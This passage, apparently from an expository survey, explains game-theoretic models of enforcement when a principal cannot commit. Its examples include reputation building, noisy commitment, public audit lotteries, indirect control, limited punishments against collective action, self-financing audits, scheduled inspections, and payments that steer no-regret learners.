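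*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) describes the solution that Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, published in 1982. Both pairs assumed that players are slightly unsure what type of principal they face. Suppose players believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the principal is a tough type that always punishes, and a violator gains 20 if spared and loses 80 if punished. Player 100 complies only if it believes the chance that the principal is tough is at least 20 per cent. An ordinary principal can therefore gain by punishing player 99 to pass for tough, provided that a season of compliance benefits it more than punishing hurts it.

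In equilibrium, the ordinary principal punishes player 99 just often enough that a punishment raises the next player's estimate to 20 per cent. If player 99's own estimate is 4 per cent, this makes the overall chance of punishment 20 per cent, which is exactly enough to deter. The required estimate is five times smaller for each earlier player: 0.8 per cent for player 98, 0.16 per cent for player 97 and 0.032 per cent for player 96. A starting estimate of one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, is above the level required for player 96, so the first 96 players all comply.

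Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general version. If opponents who play once each see all past play and think it possible that the long-lived player always uses its best fixed strategy, a patient enough long-lived player gets nearly what commitment to that strategy would bring, in every Nash equilibrium. In the inspection game the best fixed strategy is to inspect every time, at a cost of 10. The theorem therefore promises the principal a loss of about 10, which is better than 16.7 but well short of the 2 that a committed lottery would cost. (Long relationships can also support punishment when nobody suspects the principal of being tough, but that needs a different argument.)

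The theorem needs changes when players move first, because different strategies can then look the same. If no player commits a violation, nobody finds out whether the principal would have punished one.

Building a false reputation is also worth less when players can learn about the principal from other sources. In Dilmé and Kolb's model, some public news about the principal's true type arrives every season, such as a newspaper report that an agency has lost its lawyers, and this wears down a false reputation. If the news is informative enough and punishing is costly enough, players' doubt about the principal's type no longer deters all of them early on, however long the game and however patient the principal.

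A further difficulty arises when players see punishments but not the evidence behind them. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) give the example of a principal that punishes half the time. Players cannot tell whether it punishes exactly those it catches or tosses a coin, and only the first policy deters. Luo and Wolitzky show that if the principal loses less by punishing people it has caught than by punishing people who seem to have complied, players who see how often it punishes can infer that the punishments fall on cheats. A patient principal then does as well as if it had committed. If it loses more by punishing cheats, perhaps because they hire better lawyers, players expect the punishments to fall on the innocent, and a reputation for punishing is worth almost nothing.

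### When players can misread the commitment

Suppose that before the season the principal either pays 10 for a patrol that catches every violator or runs no patrol. A violation costs the principal 50 either way, because catching the violator now recovers nothing. The player's payoffs are as before. If the player cannot see the principal's decision, the principal runs no patrol, the player violates and the principal loses 50. If the player can see the decision, the principal runs the patrol, the player complies and the principal loses only 10.

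Suppose the player sees the decision only through a report that is wrong one time in a hundred. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even such slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. If the player is certain that the principal runs the patrol, it will treat any contrary report as an error and comply anyway. The principal can then save 10 by cancelling the patrol, so the player's certainty is mistaken. The only equilibrium without randomising is the bad one, in which the principal loses 50.

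van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. In the patrol example there is another equilibrium in which the principal runs the patrol about 96 per cent of the time. The player complies after a good report and violates one time in five after a bad one. The principal really does skip the patrol now and then, so a bad report is correct four times in five and the player has reason to act on it. The principal loses 10.1, almost as little as with perfect observation.

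The bad equilibrium remains, and theory alone does not fully settle which equilibrium players will reach. In a laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts.

Checking may also cost something. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games a small cost of observing the first mover leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if nobody could observe anything. A player who already knows what to expect will not bear the cost of looking, so the principal has no reason to keep its word. Commitment is less fragile in the patrol example. If looking costs 1, there is an equilibrium in which the principal runs the patrol 95 per cent of the time, the player looks one time in five, and the principal again loses 10.

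### Checking that the lottery was honest

An inspection rate is harder to observe than a patrol, because a single season shows only whether an inspector came. Deterrence depends on the rate players believe, which *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) distinguishes from the true rate for audits of people who game a scoring system. If the principal inspects 21 per cent of the time but a player believes the figure is 15 per cent, the player expects violating to be worth 5 on average and violates.

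A player that watches only its own farm learns slowly whether the principal is keeping its promised inspection rate. Even if the principal does visit one farm in five each season, a given farm has about an 11 per cent chance of going ten seasons without a visit, and that chance falls below 5 per cent only after 14 seasons. A principal with 100 farms can speed this up by promising an exact number of visits, say 21, and publishing the list of farms visited so that anyone can count them.

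The count does not show that the draw was fair, because a principal could fill its quota with farms it dislikes or farms that are easy to reach. *Recursive Inspection Games* therefore has the principal use a roulette wheel or similar device whose probabilities others can verify, and suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency and a public randomising device. A public draw prevents the principal from quietly redrawing when it dislikes the result. Brazil's government, for example, chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery.

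If the principal draws in public which farms to inspect before the season starts, the farms not drawn can pump as they like. If the evidence lasts, as accounts do, the principal can hold the draw after the season instead. If inspectors have to catch a violation as it happens, the principal can draw the list beforehand, leave it sealed with a third party and open it when the season ends, so that everyone can compare it with the visits.

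When a lottery decides punishment, as in the rule for the two farms, neither the principal nor a greedy farm will complain if the draw is rigged to spare the farm. Somebody else has to watch the draw, and the obvious candidate is a neighbour who held back. Even if the draw is honest, the inspector may not look properly and the principal may not collect the fine.

### Threats that leave something to chance

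Some punishments would hurt the principal so much that even threatening to impose them by lottery is not believable, because the principal would still have to carry them out if the draw required it. Schelling, thinking of nuclear war, proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener starts something that could end in disaster through accident, panic or misunderstanding, without promising to choose the disaster itself. The other side can avoid the risk by complying.

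Suppose a trawler is fishing illegally and already has a catch worth 20 on board. If it stays, it will do another 50 of damage. Nobody would believe a patrol boat's threat to ram it, because a collision would cost each side 1,000. But the patrol boat can drive the trawler off by manoeuvring close to it, with some probability *r* of a collision that neither captain wants. The patrol will do this if the expected cost, 1,000*r*, is less than 50, which means *r* is below 5 per cent. The trawler will stay away in the first place if 1,000*r* exceeds 20, which means *r* is above 2 per cent. The threat is therefore both credible and sufficient when *r* is between 2 and 5 per cent.

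Unlike a principal that draws lots, the patrol makes its only decision before it takes the risk, when the manoeuvre is still worth the risk, and it has nothing left to decide after a collision. The patrol therefore needs no commitment, but both it and the trawler need to know roughly how dangerous the manoeuvre is. If the true risk is 10 per cent, the patrol is taking a gamble it would have refused had it known. If the trawler thinks the risk is 1 per cent, it will fish anyway.

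The risk also accumulates when threats fail. At 3 per cent per encounter, ten encounters carry a 26 per cent chance of at least one collision.

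## Threats that are credible without commitment

The patrol boat in the last example needed no commitment, because its risky manoeuvre was worth the risk when it had to choose. A principal that punishes after the event, as in the farm example, has more trouble making its threat credible, because the harm is already done. It will punish only if doing so affects something it still cares about, such as how the players behave from now on or who keeps the fine.

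### A principal that needs the player's help

Governments often leave a region to a local ruler who can keep order more cheaply than their own troops, as Rome did with client kings along its frontiers. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared model this relationship as an infinitely repeated game.

Each season the principal either leaves the ruler in charge or sends in troops. A ruler in charge decides in private whether to make an effort. Large disturbances can happen either way, so the principal cannot tell neglect from bad luck. If it sends troops, it also chooses how much force to use beyond what is needed to restore order. Extra force hurts both the ruler and the principal, and it does not prevent disturbances.

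Suppose the ruler loses 1 a season by being diligent. The principal loses 2 a season under a diligent ruler, 12 under an idle one and 8 when it sends its own troops to keep order, in which case the ruler loses 2. If the game lasted only one season, the ruler would be idle, so the principal would send troops and use no extra force. Both would lose more than if the ruler were diligent.

Repeating the game allows a better equilibrium with two phases. In the cooperative phase, the ruler works, and the principal responds to some large disturbances with a campaign of extra force. The campaign ends after a random number of seasons, and the ruler goes back to work. If the principal ever fails to fight a campaign that is due, the ruler never works again, and the principal has to keep order itself for good, losing 8 a season. During a campaign with 4 units of extra force, the principal loses 12 a season,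 but the ruler works again afterward. The principal will therefore fight if it expects the campaign to be short enough.

The principal uses force in this equilibrium even though the ruler works in every cooperative season, because disturbances also strike diligent rulers and a ruler who was always forgiven would stop working. The lack of commitment changes how long the force lasts. Padró i Miquel and Yared prove that a committed principal would never end a campaign. Endless force is the strongest threat, so it lets the principal forgive more disturbances before carrying it out. Without commitment that threat is not credible, because a principal facing an endless campaign that loses 12 a season would drop the extra force and lose only 8. Every campaign therefore has to end, and the two sides alternate between cooperation and force forever.

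The principal can make a campaign harsher by using more force or by fighting longer, but it cannot do both. Suppose large disturbances happen in 10 per cent of seasons under a diligent ruler and 50 per cent under an idle one. Both sides value a loss next season at 80 per cent of the same loss now, and *i* units of extra force reduce the principal's payoff by *i* and the ruler's by 2√*i*. The table shows the longest campaign the principal would be willing to fight at several levels of force.

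| Extra force | Ruler's loss per season of campaign | Average length of campaign | Chance per cooperative season that one begins | Principal's average loss per season, counted from a cooperative season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21.7 seasons | 2.7% | 2.58 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 seasons | 2.3% | 2.50 |
| 9 | 8 | 2.4 seasons | 2.5% | 2.54 |
| 16 | 10 | 1.3 seasons | 2.8% | 2.61 |

The best level of force is 4. At that level, one more unit of force lowers the principal's payoff by 1 and the ruler's by 0.5, while replacing a season of cooperation with a season of campaign lowers them by 10 and 5. Either way, the principal loses 2 for each unit of harm to the ruler. Below 4, the principal loses less by adding force than by doing the same harm with a longer campaign, and above 4 the reverse is true. Very heavy force is credible only in short bursts, which the ruler fears less than a longer, milder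 campaign.

If disturbances harm the principal twice as much, the best level of force in this example rises from 4 to 9. Campaigns begin less often, in 1.7 per cent of cooperative seasons, and last five seasons on average. Padró i Miquel and Yared prove that campaigns always become more intense and less frequent when disturbances harm the principal more or force burdens it less, but they may become longer or shorter. If effort becomes more burdensome for the ruler, campaigns become more intense and more frequent. They also become shorter, because frequent campaigns make cooperation less valuable to the principal, which will then not fight as long to restore it.

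The principal's threat of force is weaker when it has an attractive alternative. If it could end all disturbances by granting the region independence, an outcome worse for it than a diligent ruler but better than using its own troops, it would not carry out a campaign that was worse than independence. Campaigns would have to be shorter and therefore more frequent. If the principal can replace the ruler with little loss, it does so instead of ever using force. Payments to a ruler who keeps order can also make force unnecessary, provided both sides are patient enough and the early seasons go well.

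The equilibrium is vulnerable to renegotiation, because when a campaign is due, both sides would gain by skipping it and going on as before. If they can agree to do so, the ruler has nothing to fear and the equilibrium unravels. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that only permanent rule by the principal's own troops passes a standard test of whether plans survive renegotiation. They find temporary, repeated and often excessive interventions in early imperial Rome, the Chechen wars and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Because they chose these cases as examples of indirect control, the evidence shows that the model fits some histories but not how often it fails.

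### Adding a device to repeated play

In repeated play, the threat of a return to 4 can be enough to keep the two players on the wireless channel at 3 if they value the next round at least 53 per cent as much as the present one. In *Repeated Games With Intervention*, Xiao, Park and van der Schaar (2011) add an intervention device that remembers past rounds and show that the players then need less patience.

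Suppose the device answers a deviation by adding 3 units of interference in every later round. The players then settle at 3 each, with a quality of 3, and get 9 instead of the 16 they would get without the device. A player who deviates gains 2.25 once and loses 9 in every later round, so it stays at the target if it values the next round at least 20 per cent as much as the current one. This low threshold helps in networks whose users come and go, because a user who may soon leave gives little weight to later rounds. The harsher threat also lets the players sustain outcomes they could not sustain alone.

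In Xiao and colleagues' model, however, the device is not a player. It has no objective of its own and follows whatever rule the designer has programmed. Subgame perfection therefore applies only to the users' plans, and the model assumes that the interference is credible. An operator who cared about the users and ran the device by hand would want to switch the interference off as soon as it began.

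Such an operator can be credible if the punishment is short and skipping it lowers later payoffs. Suppose the operator jams the channel for one round after a deviation, and the players switch to 4 permanently if it doesn't. Jamming lowers the average payoff from 18 to 9 for one round, while skipping it lowers the average to 16 in every later round. An operator that cares about the average payoff will jam if it values the next round at 82 per cent or more of the current one, whereas the players need only 25 per cent. This combination suits a permanent operator with short-term users, provided that newcomers learn what the operator did before they arrived.

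### The last punishment

If these principals skip a punishment, they lose the players' future cooperation. A principal with a limited stock of punishments has the opposite problem, because using one may leave later players undeterred. It may therefore prefer to save its last punishment. Ranked enforcement avoided this problem by assuming that the principal could commit to punishing.

Jehiel and Leduc (2025) analyse this choice in *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*. Players get the chance, one after another and at random times, to do something the principal dislikes, such as publicly backing a protest movement. Joining is worth more to each player the more others join. The principal also gets opportunities to respond at random times, and at each one it can use a punishment from a fixed stock on someone chosen at random from all who have joined so far.

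Suppose a player gains 3 from joining if everybody else joins too, and loses 10 if punished. The principal has one punishment left and nearly always gets a chance to respond before the next player moves. Punishing the first player who joins might seem enough, since nobody would accept a loss of 10 for a gain of 3.

Suppose everyone expects the principal to punish at its first opportunity. If it punishes the first joiner, it has no punishments left and all later players join freely. If it holds back, a second joiner would expect a punishment soon and a one-half chance of being the victim, an average loss of 5, so the second player stays out. The principal would do better to spare the first joiner, so the expectation that it always punishes at its first opportunity cannot be correct.

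Working backwards shows where this restraint must end:

1. Suppose three players have joined. A fourth would face at most a one-quarter chance of a loss of 10, or 2.5 on average, which is less than 3. The fourth joins even if punishment is imminent, and so do all who follow. Saving the punishment no longer protects anything, so the principal uses it.
2. Suppose two players have joined. If a third joins, the principal will punish, for the reason just given, and the third player faces a one-third chance of losing 10. That is 3.33 on average, more than 3, so the third player stays out.

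Let *m* be the smallest group in which the risk is too diluted to deter, here 4. With one punishment in stock, at most *m* − 2 players join, which is two here. Each further punishment lowers this limit by one until it reaches zero. With two punishments, the principal is willing to use one when a second player joins, because the one that remains still keeps the third out. The second player foresees this and stays out too.

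A harsher punishment can therefore deter less. If it lowers a player's payoff by 5, a group of two is enough to dilute it, and nobody joins. If it lowers the payoff by 10, up to two players may join, and if by 29, up to eight. A severe punishment still deters when many players share the risk, so the principal has reason to save it for longer, and early offenders can count on that. Jehiel and Leduc compare this with a country that threatens to use a nuclear weapon over a small offence. They note that players can reach these maximums in equilibrium when joining benefits even a player who acts alone.

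When joining is worthwhile only if enough others take part, the same reasoning favours the principal. Suppose the movement is worthless to its members unless at least three join. Since no more than two ever will, nobody starts. A principal who reacts quickly can therefore deter any number of players with one punishment. If the principal is slow and the players' opportunities come fast, everybody joins, because the early ones know that a crowd will form before the principal can act, which delays and dilutes the punishment.

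Speed does not help the principal if all the players act at once. If 1,000 people consider joining a demonstration on the same day, the principal can react only to the whole crowd. Everyone joining is an equilibrium as long as each person's chance of punishment is below 3/10, so the principal needs more than 300 punishments to rule it out. Jehiel and Leduc conclude that street demonstrations still protect their participants in a way that separate statements on social media do not.

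The results change if the principal can choose whom to punish. Suppose everyone expects it to punish the first person who joins. Once one person has joined, the others will feel safe and join too, whether or not the punishment has happened yet. Saving the punishment would deter no one, so the principal might as well use it on the first joiner. Nobody wants to be first, so nobody joins. Ranked enforcement produces the same outcome but requires commitment. Without commitment, other expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If joining pays even for a lone player, and everyone expects the principal to ignore nine joiners and punish the tenth, nine will join. A principal that can commit to punishing the first joiner removes this ambiguity, and it no longer has to react faster than the players move.

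Some players may not fear punishment at all. If the principal has committed to punishing the first joiner and cannot recognise these players, it has to punish each of them until it has no punishments left, and then everybody joins. If it can recognise them, it can let them join unpunished and keep its last punishment as a threat to the rest, so recognising them helps it more than having more punishments would.

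A principal that reacts quickly can manage with few punishments, but it still needs a reason to use them. Jehiel and Leduc build that reason into the principal's payoff by assuming that it slightly prefers to punish when it has nothing left to protect. If punishing lowered its payoff even slightly, as in the farm example, the principal would not punish once three players had joined. The third player would then have nothing to fear, and so neither would the second or the first.

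### Making an audit pay for itself

Money is the most obvious motive for carrying out a threat. A principal that keeps the fines will want to collect them from people it knows to be guilty, but if the rule works, there are no guilty people to find. *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (Pollrich, 2015), a short paper marked as preliminary, offers a way around this problem.

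A principal buys from a supplier whose costs are low or high, and only the supplier knows which. A low-cost supplier is tempted to claim high costs and charge more. The principal can audit the claim at a cost, and the contract can set penalties up to a maximum. A principal that could commit to auditing would set the penalty for lying at its maximum, impose no penalty on honest suppliers, and save money by auditing rarely. Baron and Besanko established this in 1984, and economists call it the maximum punishment principle. Without commitment, this result no longer holds, because a principal that expects honesty has no reason to audit, as in the inspection game.

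Pollrich's solution is a small charge on honest suppliers. Suppose half of all suppliers have low costs, an audit costs 10 and the maximum penalty is 50. Under the contract, an audited supplier that claimed high costs pays 10 if the audit confirms the claim and 50 if it does not. An audit always recovers at least its cost, and exactly its cost if all claims are honest, so the principal is willing to audit one claim in five.

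The principal adds 2 to the price it pays for high-cost supplies so that the charge, which honest suppliers pay one time in five, does not leave them worse off. A low-cost supplier who lied would get the extra 2 but lose 50 one time in five, so on average it would get 8 less than from lying without audits. The principal can therefore pay low-cost suppliers 8 less without tempting them to lie. It saves 8 on each supplier in the low-cost half and spends 2 on each in the high-cost half, an average gain of 3 per supplier.

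An audit that makes mistakes can also make the threat credible. Suppose the contract allows only two penalties, 0 and 50, and the audit always detects a liar but also wrongly condemns one honest high-cost supplier in five. Auditing an honest claim then brings in 10 on average, which equals the cost of the audit, and the principal gains 3 per supplier as before. With an error-free audit and the same two penalties, auditing an honest claim would bring in nothing. Pollrich shows that the principal would then do best not to audit at all for a range of maximum penalties, which starts at 20 in this example.

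This reverses the usual value of a precise signal, but only within narrow limits. The principal must be able to commit to the contract's prices and penalties, even though it cannot commit to auditing. The charge must also closely match the cost of an audit. A charge of 11 would lead the principal to audit every claim, and a charge of 9 would lead it to audit none if it expected only honest ones. At exactly 10 the principal is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so only the players' expectations keep it auditing one claim in five.

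### Inspecting on a timetable

Many principals earn nothing from inspections but would lose a great deal if the players stopped taking them seriously. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) studies one such principal that deals indefinitely with a single player, such as a bank or a factory. The player's compliance can change only when a random shock arrives, and its effort determines how likely it is to be compliant after each shock. The player knows whether it is compliant and reports this to the principal, which can check the report only through a costly inspection. The principal can impose fines up to the point where the player would rather quit.

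Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest equilibrium in which the player always works and always reports honestly. The principal inspects at fixed intervals for as long as the player reports compliance, though the principal always knows what it will find. A player that admits a breach pays a fine at once and a steady charge until it is compliant again, with no inspections in the meantime. The fine grows with the time since the last inspection, so that the player does not hide a breach in the hope of repairing it before the next one.

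The principal keeps to its timetable because the player would notice a missed visit. The player would conclude that the principal had stopped watching and would stop working, and the principal would lose more from this breakdown than from carrying out the inspection. If the dates were random, the player could not tell whether the principal had skipped an inspection or the draw had not called for one. To keep the principal from postponing, the equilibrium would have to leave it equally well off at every possible date. But then the principal would do just as well by choosing one of these dates for certain, so it gains nothing from randomising.

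A principal that could commit to random inspections would need far fewer of them. Suppose effort lowers the player's payoff by 1 a year and leads to compliance after nine shocks in ten. Shocks arrive once a year on average, both sides discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and the harshest punishment lowers the player's payoff by 50. By Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, a principal that cannot commit has to inspect after every three years of unbroken compliance. With commitment, a random inspection every 31 compliant years on average would be enough. Under a timetable, a player that has just passed an inspection can stop making an effort for a while and hope that a later shock restores compliance before the next one. Random inspections prevent this because they can come at any time.

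The gap widens when compliance is less persistent. With five shocks a year, the interval between scheduled inspections shrinks to about ten and a half months, while the committed random rate barely changes. As shocks become more frequent, the cost of scheduled inspections grows without limit, because only an imminent inspection gives the player a reason to make an effort now.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest separating the decision to inspect from the cost of inspecting. In German banking supervision, one authority schedules the audits and the Bundesbank, the central bank, carries them out, so the first authority saves nothing by skipping one. Handing all oversight to a contractor would not help, because the contractor would also be tempted to skip audits.

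### Inspecting in order to find out

A principal that expects to learn something from an inspection does not need a timetable to make it inspect. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) studies a model without fines, in which players do not react to a skipped inspection. The principal might be a donor that pays out aid only while it thinks the recipient is likely enough to be using the money well. As before, the recipient's conduct depends on its effort and persists over time, and the donor can observe it only by inspecting.

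After a good report, the donor trusts the recipient and pays without checking. The recipient then stops making an effort, and trust declines. Once the donor has enough doubt to make an inspection worthwhile, it starts inspecting at random while the recipient makes a partial effort. As in the one-shot inspection game, neither side can keep to a predictable choice, and random inspection is credible because the recipient may be cheating.

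After a bad report the donor stops paying, and what happens next depends on the recipient's expectations, which are self-fulfilling. If the recipient expects another inspection, it works as hard as it can, trust recovers, and the donor inspects as soon as a good result has become likely enough. If it expects no further inspection, it gives up, and the donor has no reason to inspect again. The two sides can avoid this breakdown more easily if the recipient can report its own improvement, but communication does not help when trust is high, because their interests then conflict too sharply.

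Cheaper inspections can make matters worse, because the donor would inspect more often, the recipient would gain less from the relationship, and the equilibria in which the recipient makes an effort might disappear. If the donor could commit, it would eventually either give up or keep paying while inspecting at a constant rate, and in the second case the recipient would always work.

The model predicts a break after each inspection, and the US agency for workplace safety specifies at least two years between inspections of the same site. An agency could have many other reasons for such a rule, including fairness and a shortage of staff. The cycles of rising corruption, frozen aid and reform that scholars have described in Pakistan and Kenya fit the model more closely, because they include the recovery as well as the decline.

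### Which promise to keep

A regulator might be able to commit to how strictly it will treat a firm but not to when it will inspect, or the reverse. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) compares these two cases. In the model, only the firm knows the lowest pollution limit under which it is willing to operate, but an inspection reveals it. The regulator wants to hold every firm to exactly that limit. It cannot charge or pay the firm, and if a firm rejects its limit, the firm closes and both sides get nothing.

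Suppose 1,000 firms have lowest acceptable limits spread evenly from 0 to 10. A firm whose lowest limit is *t* is worth 40 − 3*t* to the regulator, less the square of any excess in the limit it receives, and an inspection costs 16. If the regulator always knows in advance whether a given report leads to an inspection, its best plan has these parts:

- Firms that decline an inspection get a limit of 4. Those between 0 and 4 accept it.
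- Firms between 4 and 8 ask for an inspection and get exactly the limit they need.
- Firms above 8 are worth less than an inspection costs. They decline one, reject the limit of 4 and close.

At a limit of 4, the cost of inspecting one more firm equals the harm from raising the limit for all the cleaner firms.

A regulator that can commit only to limits can carry out this plan without promising to inspect. It commits to a limit of 0 for any firm that asks for an inspection and does not get one. Those firms would all reject that limit, so the regulator would get nothing from them. Inspecting gives it 6 per firm on average after the cost, so it inspects.

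A regulator that can commit only to inspections will set whatever limit it likes best once a firm has declined one. With firms spread evenly, that limit is still 4. But if there were 2,500 firms above 8 instead of 200, the regulator would prefer to raise the limit to 10 and keep them open, which would also relax the limit for all the clean firms. To avoid this, it has to inspect some firms above 8 at a loss, until too few remain to make raising the limit worthwhile.

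Ahmadzadeh proves that committing to limits is always worth at least as much to the regulator as committing to inspections. The two are equally valuable if even the dirtiest firm is worth inspecting. In that case, promising only to inspect any firm that asks achieves as much as full commitment to limits and to non-random inspections.

A regulator that could commit to both would do even better by inspecting at random. It would inspect firms in the middle range with some probability and reward those that had told the truth with a looser limit than it would like. Without commitment this reward is not credible, because once the regulator learns what a firm needs, it wants to set the limit at exactly that level. If the regulator can make only one of the two promises, it can do no better than to inspect a firm for certain or not at all.

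### Where the conditions conflict

In all these models except the one with the programmed device, the principal acts because holding back would not leave it better off at that moment. By holding back, it would lose a ruler's effort, the price of an audit, information it wants, or the business of a firm that would close. It is hard to strengthen one of these motives without weakening another.

In the indirect-control model, a principal with a valuable future punishes because it would otherwise lose the ruler's cooperation. If a principal has only one punishment left, a valuable future instead makes it hold back, because everyone would stop obeying once that punishment was used. The incentives differ because punishing uses up the second principal's means to punish again. An agency whose enforcement budget is renewed every year and lapses if unspent is closer to the first case, and an agency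 that draws on a fixed legal fund is closer to the second. Adding money to the fund makes the agency's threats more credible, but making each lawsuit more damaging may not.

When the principal has committed itself and sees actions exactly, making punishments more severe has almost no downside. Without commitment, a principal that uses heavier force will fight a shorter campaign, and a harsher single punishment may go unused for longer. A principal that wants its threats believed may also have to give up things that would protect it if the threats failed, such as a settlement it could accept with little loss or enough troops to do the ruler's job well. Ahmadzadeh's regulator goes furthest, arranging to get nothing if it does not inspect.

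A principal that profits from punishing has a reliable reason to punish, but not to punish only the guilty. The audit recovers its cost from honest suppliers, so the principal has no reason to look for dishonest ones. It would even invent a violation to collect the penalty of 50 from an honest supplier if it could. Suppliers are deterred only by the difference between that penalty and the charge of 10, so deterrence depends on the principal's commitment to those terms.

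The conflict is sharpest for lotteries. Randomising lets a committed principal inspect far less, but players cannot see whether it has broken a promise to randomise. Without commitment, a lottery is credible only if the principal is indifferent to its outcome. This requires either a charge that exactly covers the cost of an audit or players who cheat often enough to make checking worthwhile. Without commitment or such a charge, a principal that wants full compliance has to inspect on predictable dates, and in the example above it inspects nearly nine times as often.

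## Promised payments and players who learn

A principal that cannot punish players may still be able to pay them. Schelling's rule was that a promise costs money when it works, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, found an exception in which a promise costs nothing because the payment is due only for an outcome that the promise itself prevents.

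Their principal commits to paying players amounts that depend on the combination of actions they choose. It cannot fine anyone, forbid an action or change the rules of the game. The model assumes only that players avoid dominated actions, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Players need not expect each other to play a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two players each pick one of two servers. A player alone on the fast server gets 6, and a player alone on the slow server gets 4. If both pick the same server, each gets half that amount.

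| Player 1, player 2 | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Both outcomes in which the players use different servers are Nash equilibria, but the players cannot tell which one to aim for. If each picks the fast server with probability 0.8, which is also an equilibrium, they collide 68 per cent of the time and average 3.6.

The principal promises player 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and player 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Player 1 now does better with the fast server whatever player 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). Player 2 does better with the slow server whatever player 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). So player 1 chooses the fast server, player 2 chooses the slow one, and the principal owes nothing. Promises of a little over 1 and a little over 4 would have been enough, but the larger ones add no expense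 because they are never paid.

Such a promise needs as much commitment as a threat. If both players did pick the fast server, the principal would rather keep its 10. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume the players trust the principal to pay, and describe this reliability as its only source of power.

They also prove that to secure any given combination of actions, the principal must pay the sum of what each player could gain by departing from it alone. This price is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain, and positive for every other combination. *Game Implementation* (2022) extends the result to sets of outcomes. A principal can confine each player to a set of actions at no cost exactly when no player wants to leave its own set while the others stay in theirs.

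The formula requires the principal to know the payoffs. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, a player's payoffs depend on a state that only the player sees. In the first state, the promise for action U has to be at least 7 higher than the promise for action D. In the second, it has to be at least 1 lower. The principal has to make the same promises in both states, so no amount of money secures the target.

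### Why a prisoner's dilemma costs money to fix by payment

For the two farms, the formula gives a cost of 2 a season, about the same as simple rewards in the opening example, so a cleverer scheme of promises would not be cheaper. A credible threat of a certain deduction still costs nothing if the principal sees exactly how much the farms pump.

A principal that can only pay has to raise a farm's payoff from mutual restraint, which happens every season, while one that can punish lowers the payoff from an action that nobody takes.

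One advantage of payment over threats is that the farms find out within a season whether the principal keeps its promise. They can't check this with a threat that works, because the principal never has to carry it out.

### Players who adjust instead of calculating

So far, the players have worked out their best choices from a description of the game. Software that bids in online advertising auctions uses a simpler method, adjusting to results as it goes. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) note in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* that such programs may play thousands or millions of auctions an hour. They also cite studies of large auction datasets in which bidders mostly behaved as no-regret learners would.

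A player's regret after *T* rounds is the most it could have earned by playing the same action in every round, given what the others did, minus what it earned. Suppose a farm's neighbour is restrained for ten seasons, while the farm is restrained in four and greedy in six. The farm earns 4 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 36. It would have earned 40 by being greedy every season, so its regret is 4, or 0.4 a season. A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on, whatever the others do.

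Many simple procedures have this property. Multiplicative weights, for example, makes the probability of each action grow exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 83.

The definition of regret ignores how the other players would have reacted to a different choice. Two no-regret farms therefore learn to be greedy, since greed would have earned each of them one unit more in every past season.

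### Steering with payments that shrink

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask whether a principal can bring no-regret learners to an equilibrium of its choice. The principal knows the game and a limit on the players' regret, but not how they choose their actions. The task is trivial with unlimited money, so they ask how little money is enough.

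A fixed total budget is not enough. Suppose two players can coordinate on A or on B, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the principal wants B and has 10 to spend. The proof constructs learners that, after an opening phase of 100 rounds, play A whenever mutual A is an equilibrium of the game with that round's payments. To stop mutual A from being an equilibrium, the principal has to offer more than 1/2 for some other combination, and the learners then play that combination. The budget covers at most 20 such rounds, and these add too little regret to disqualify them as no-regret learners. In all other rounds after the opening phase, they play A.

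The principal succeeds if its total spending is allowed to grow, even though its average spending per round shrinks to zero. It pays each player who chooses the target action a small bonus, plus 1 if anyone else has departed from the target. The payment of 1 means that a player never loses by sticking to the target when others don't. Together, the two payments make the target action better than any alternative by at least the bonus, whatever the others do.

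Each departure therefore adds at least the bonus to a player's regret. If regret can't exceed 100 and the bonus is 0.1, the player departs at most 1,000 times. A smaller bonus saves money but permits more departures, and the best bonus shrinks as the game gets longer. The table applies this argument to two players whose regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Bonus | Share of rounds in which a player departs, at most | Average payment per player, at most | Total per player, at most |
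|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 63,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2 million |

The target must already be an equilibrium, as it was for the two servers. The principal also has to see enough of the game. When players move in several stages and the principal sees only the moves they actually make, no fixed cap on the payment per round works for every game. The proof uses a group of *n* hunters who can catch hares alone or a stag together. Suppose everyone hunts hares. The principal wants to reward a player who hunts stags instead, without also having to pay once everyone hunts stags. It can do this only in a situation that arises 1/*n* as often as the one in which hunting hares yields a payoff. With a hare worth 1/2, the reward must exceed *n*/2, which is 50 for a hundred hunters. Steering becomes possible again if the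 cap can rise with the length of the game.

### When the principal has to learn the payoffs

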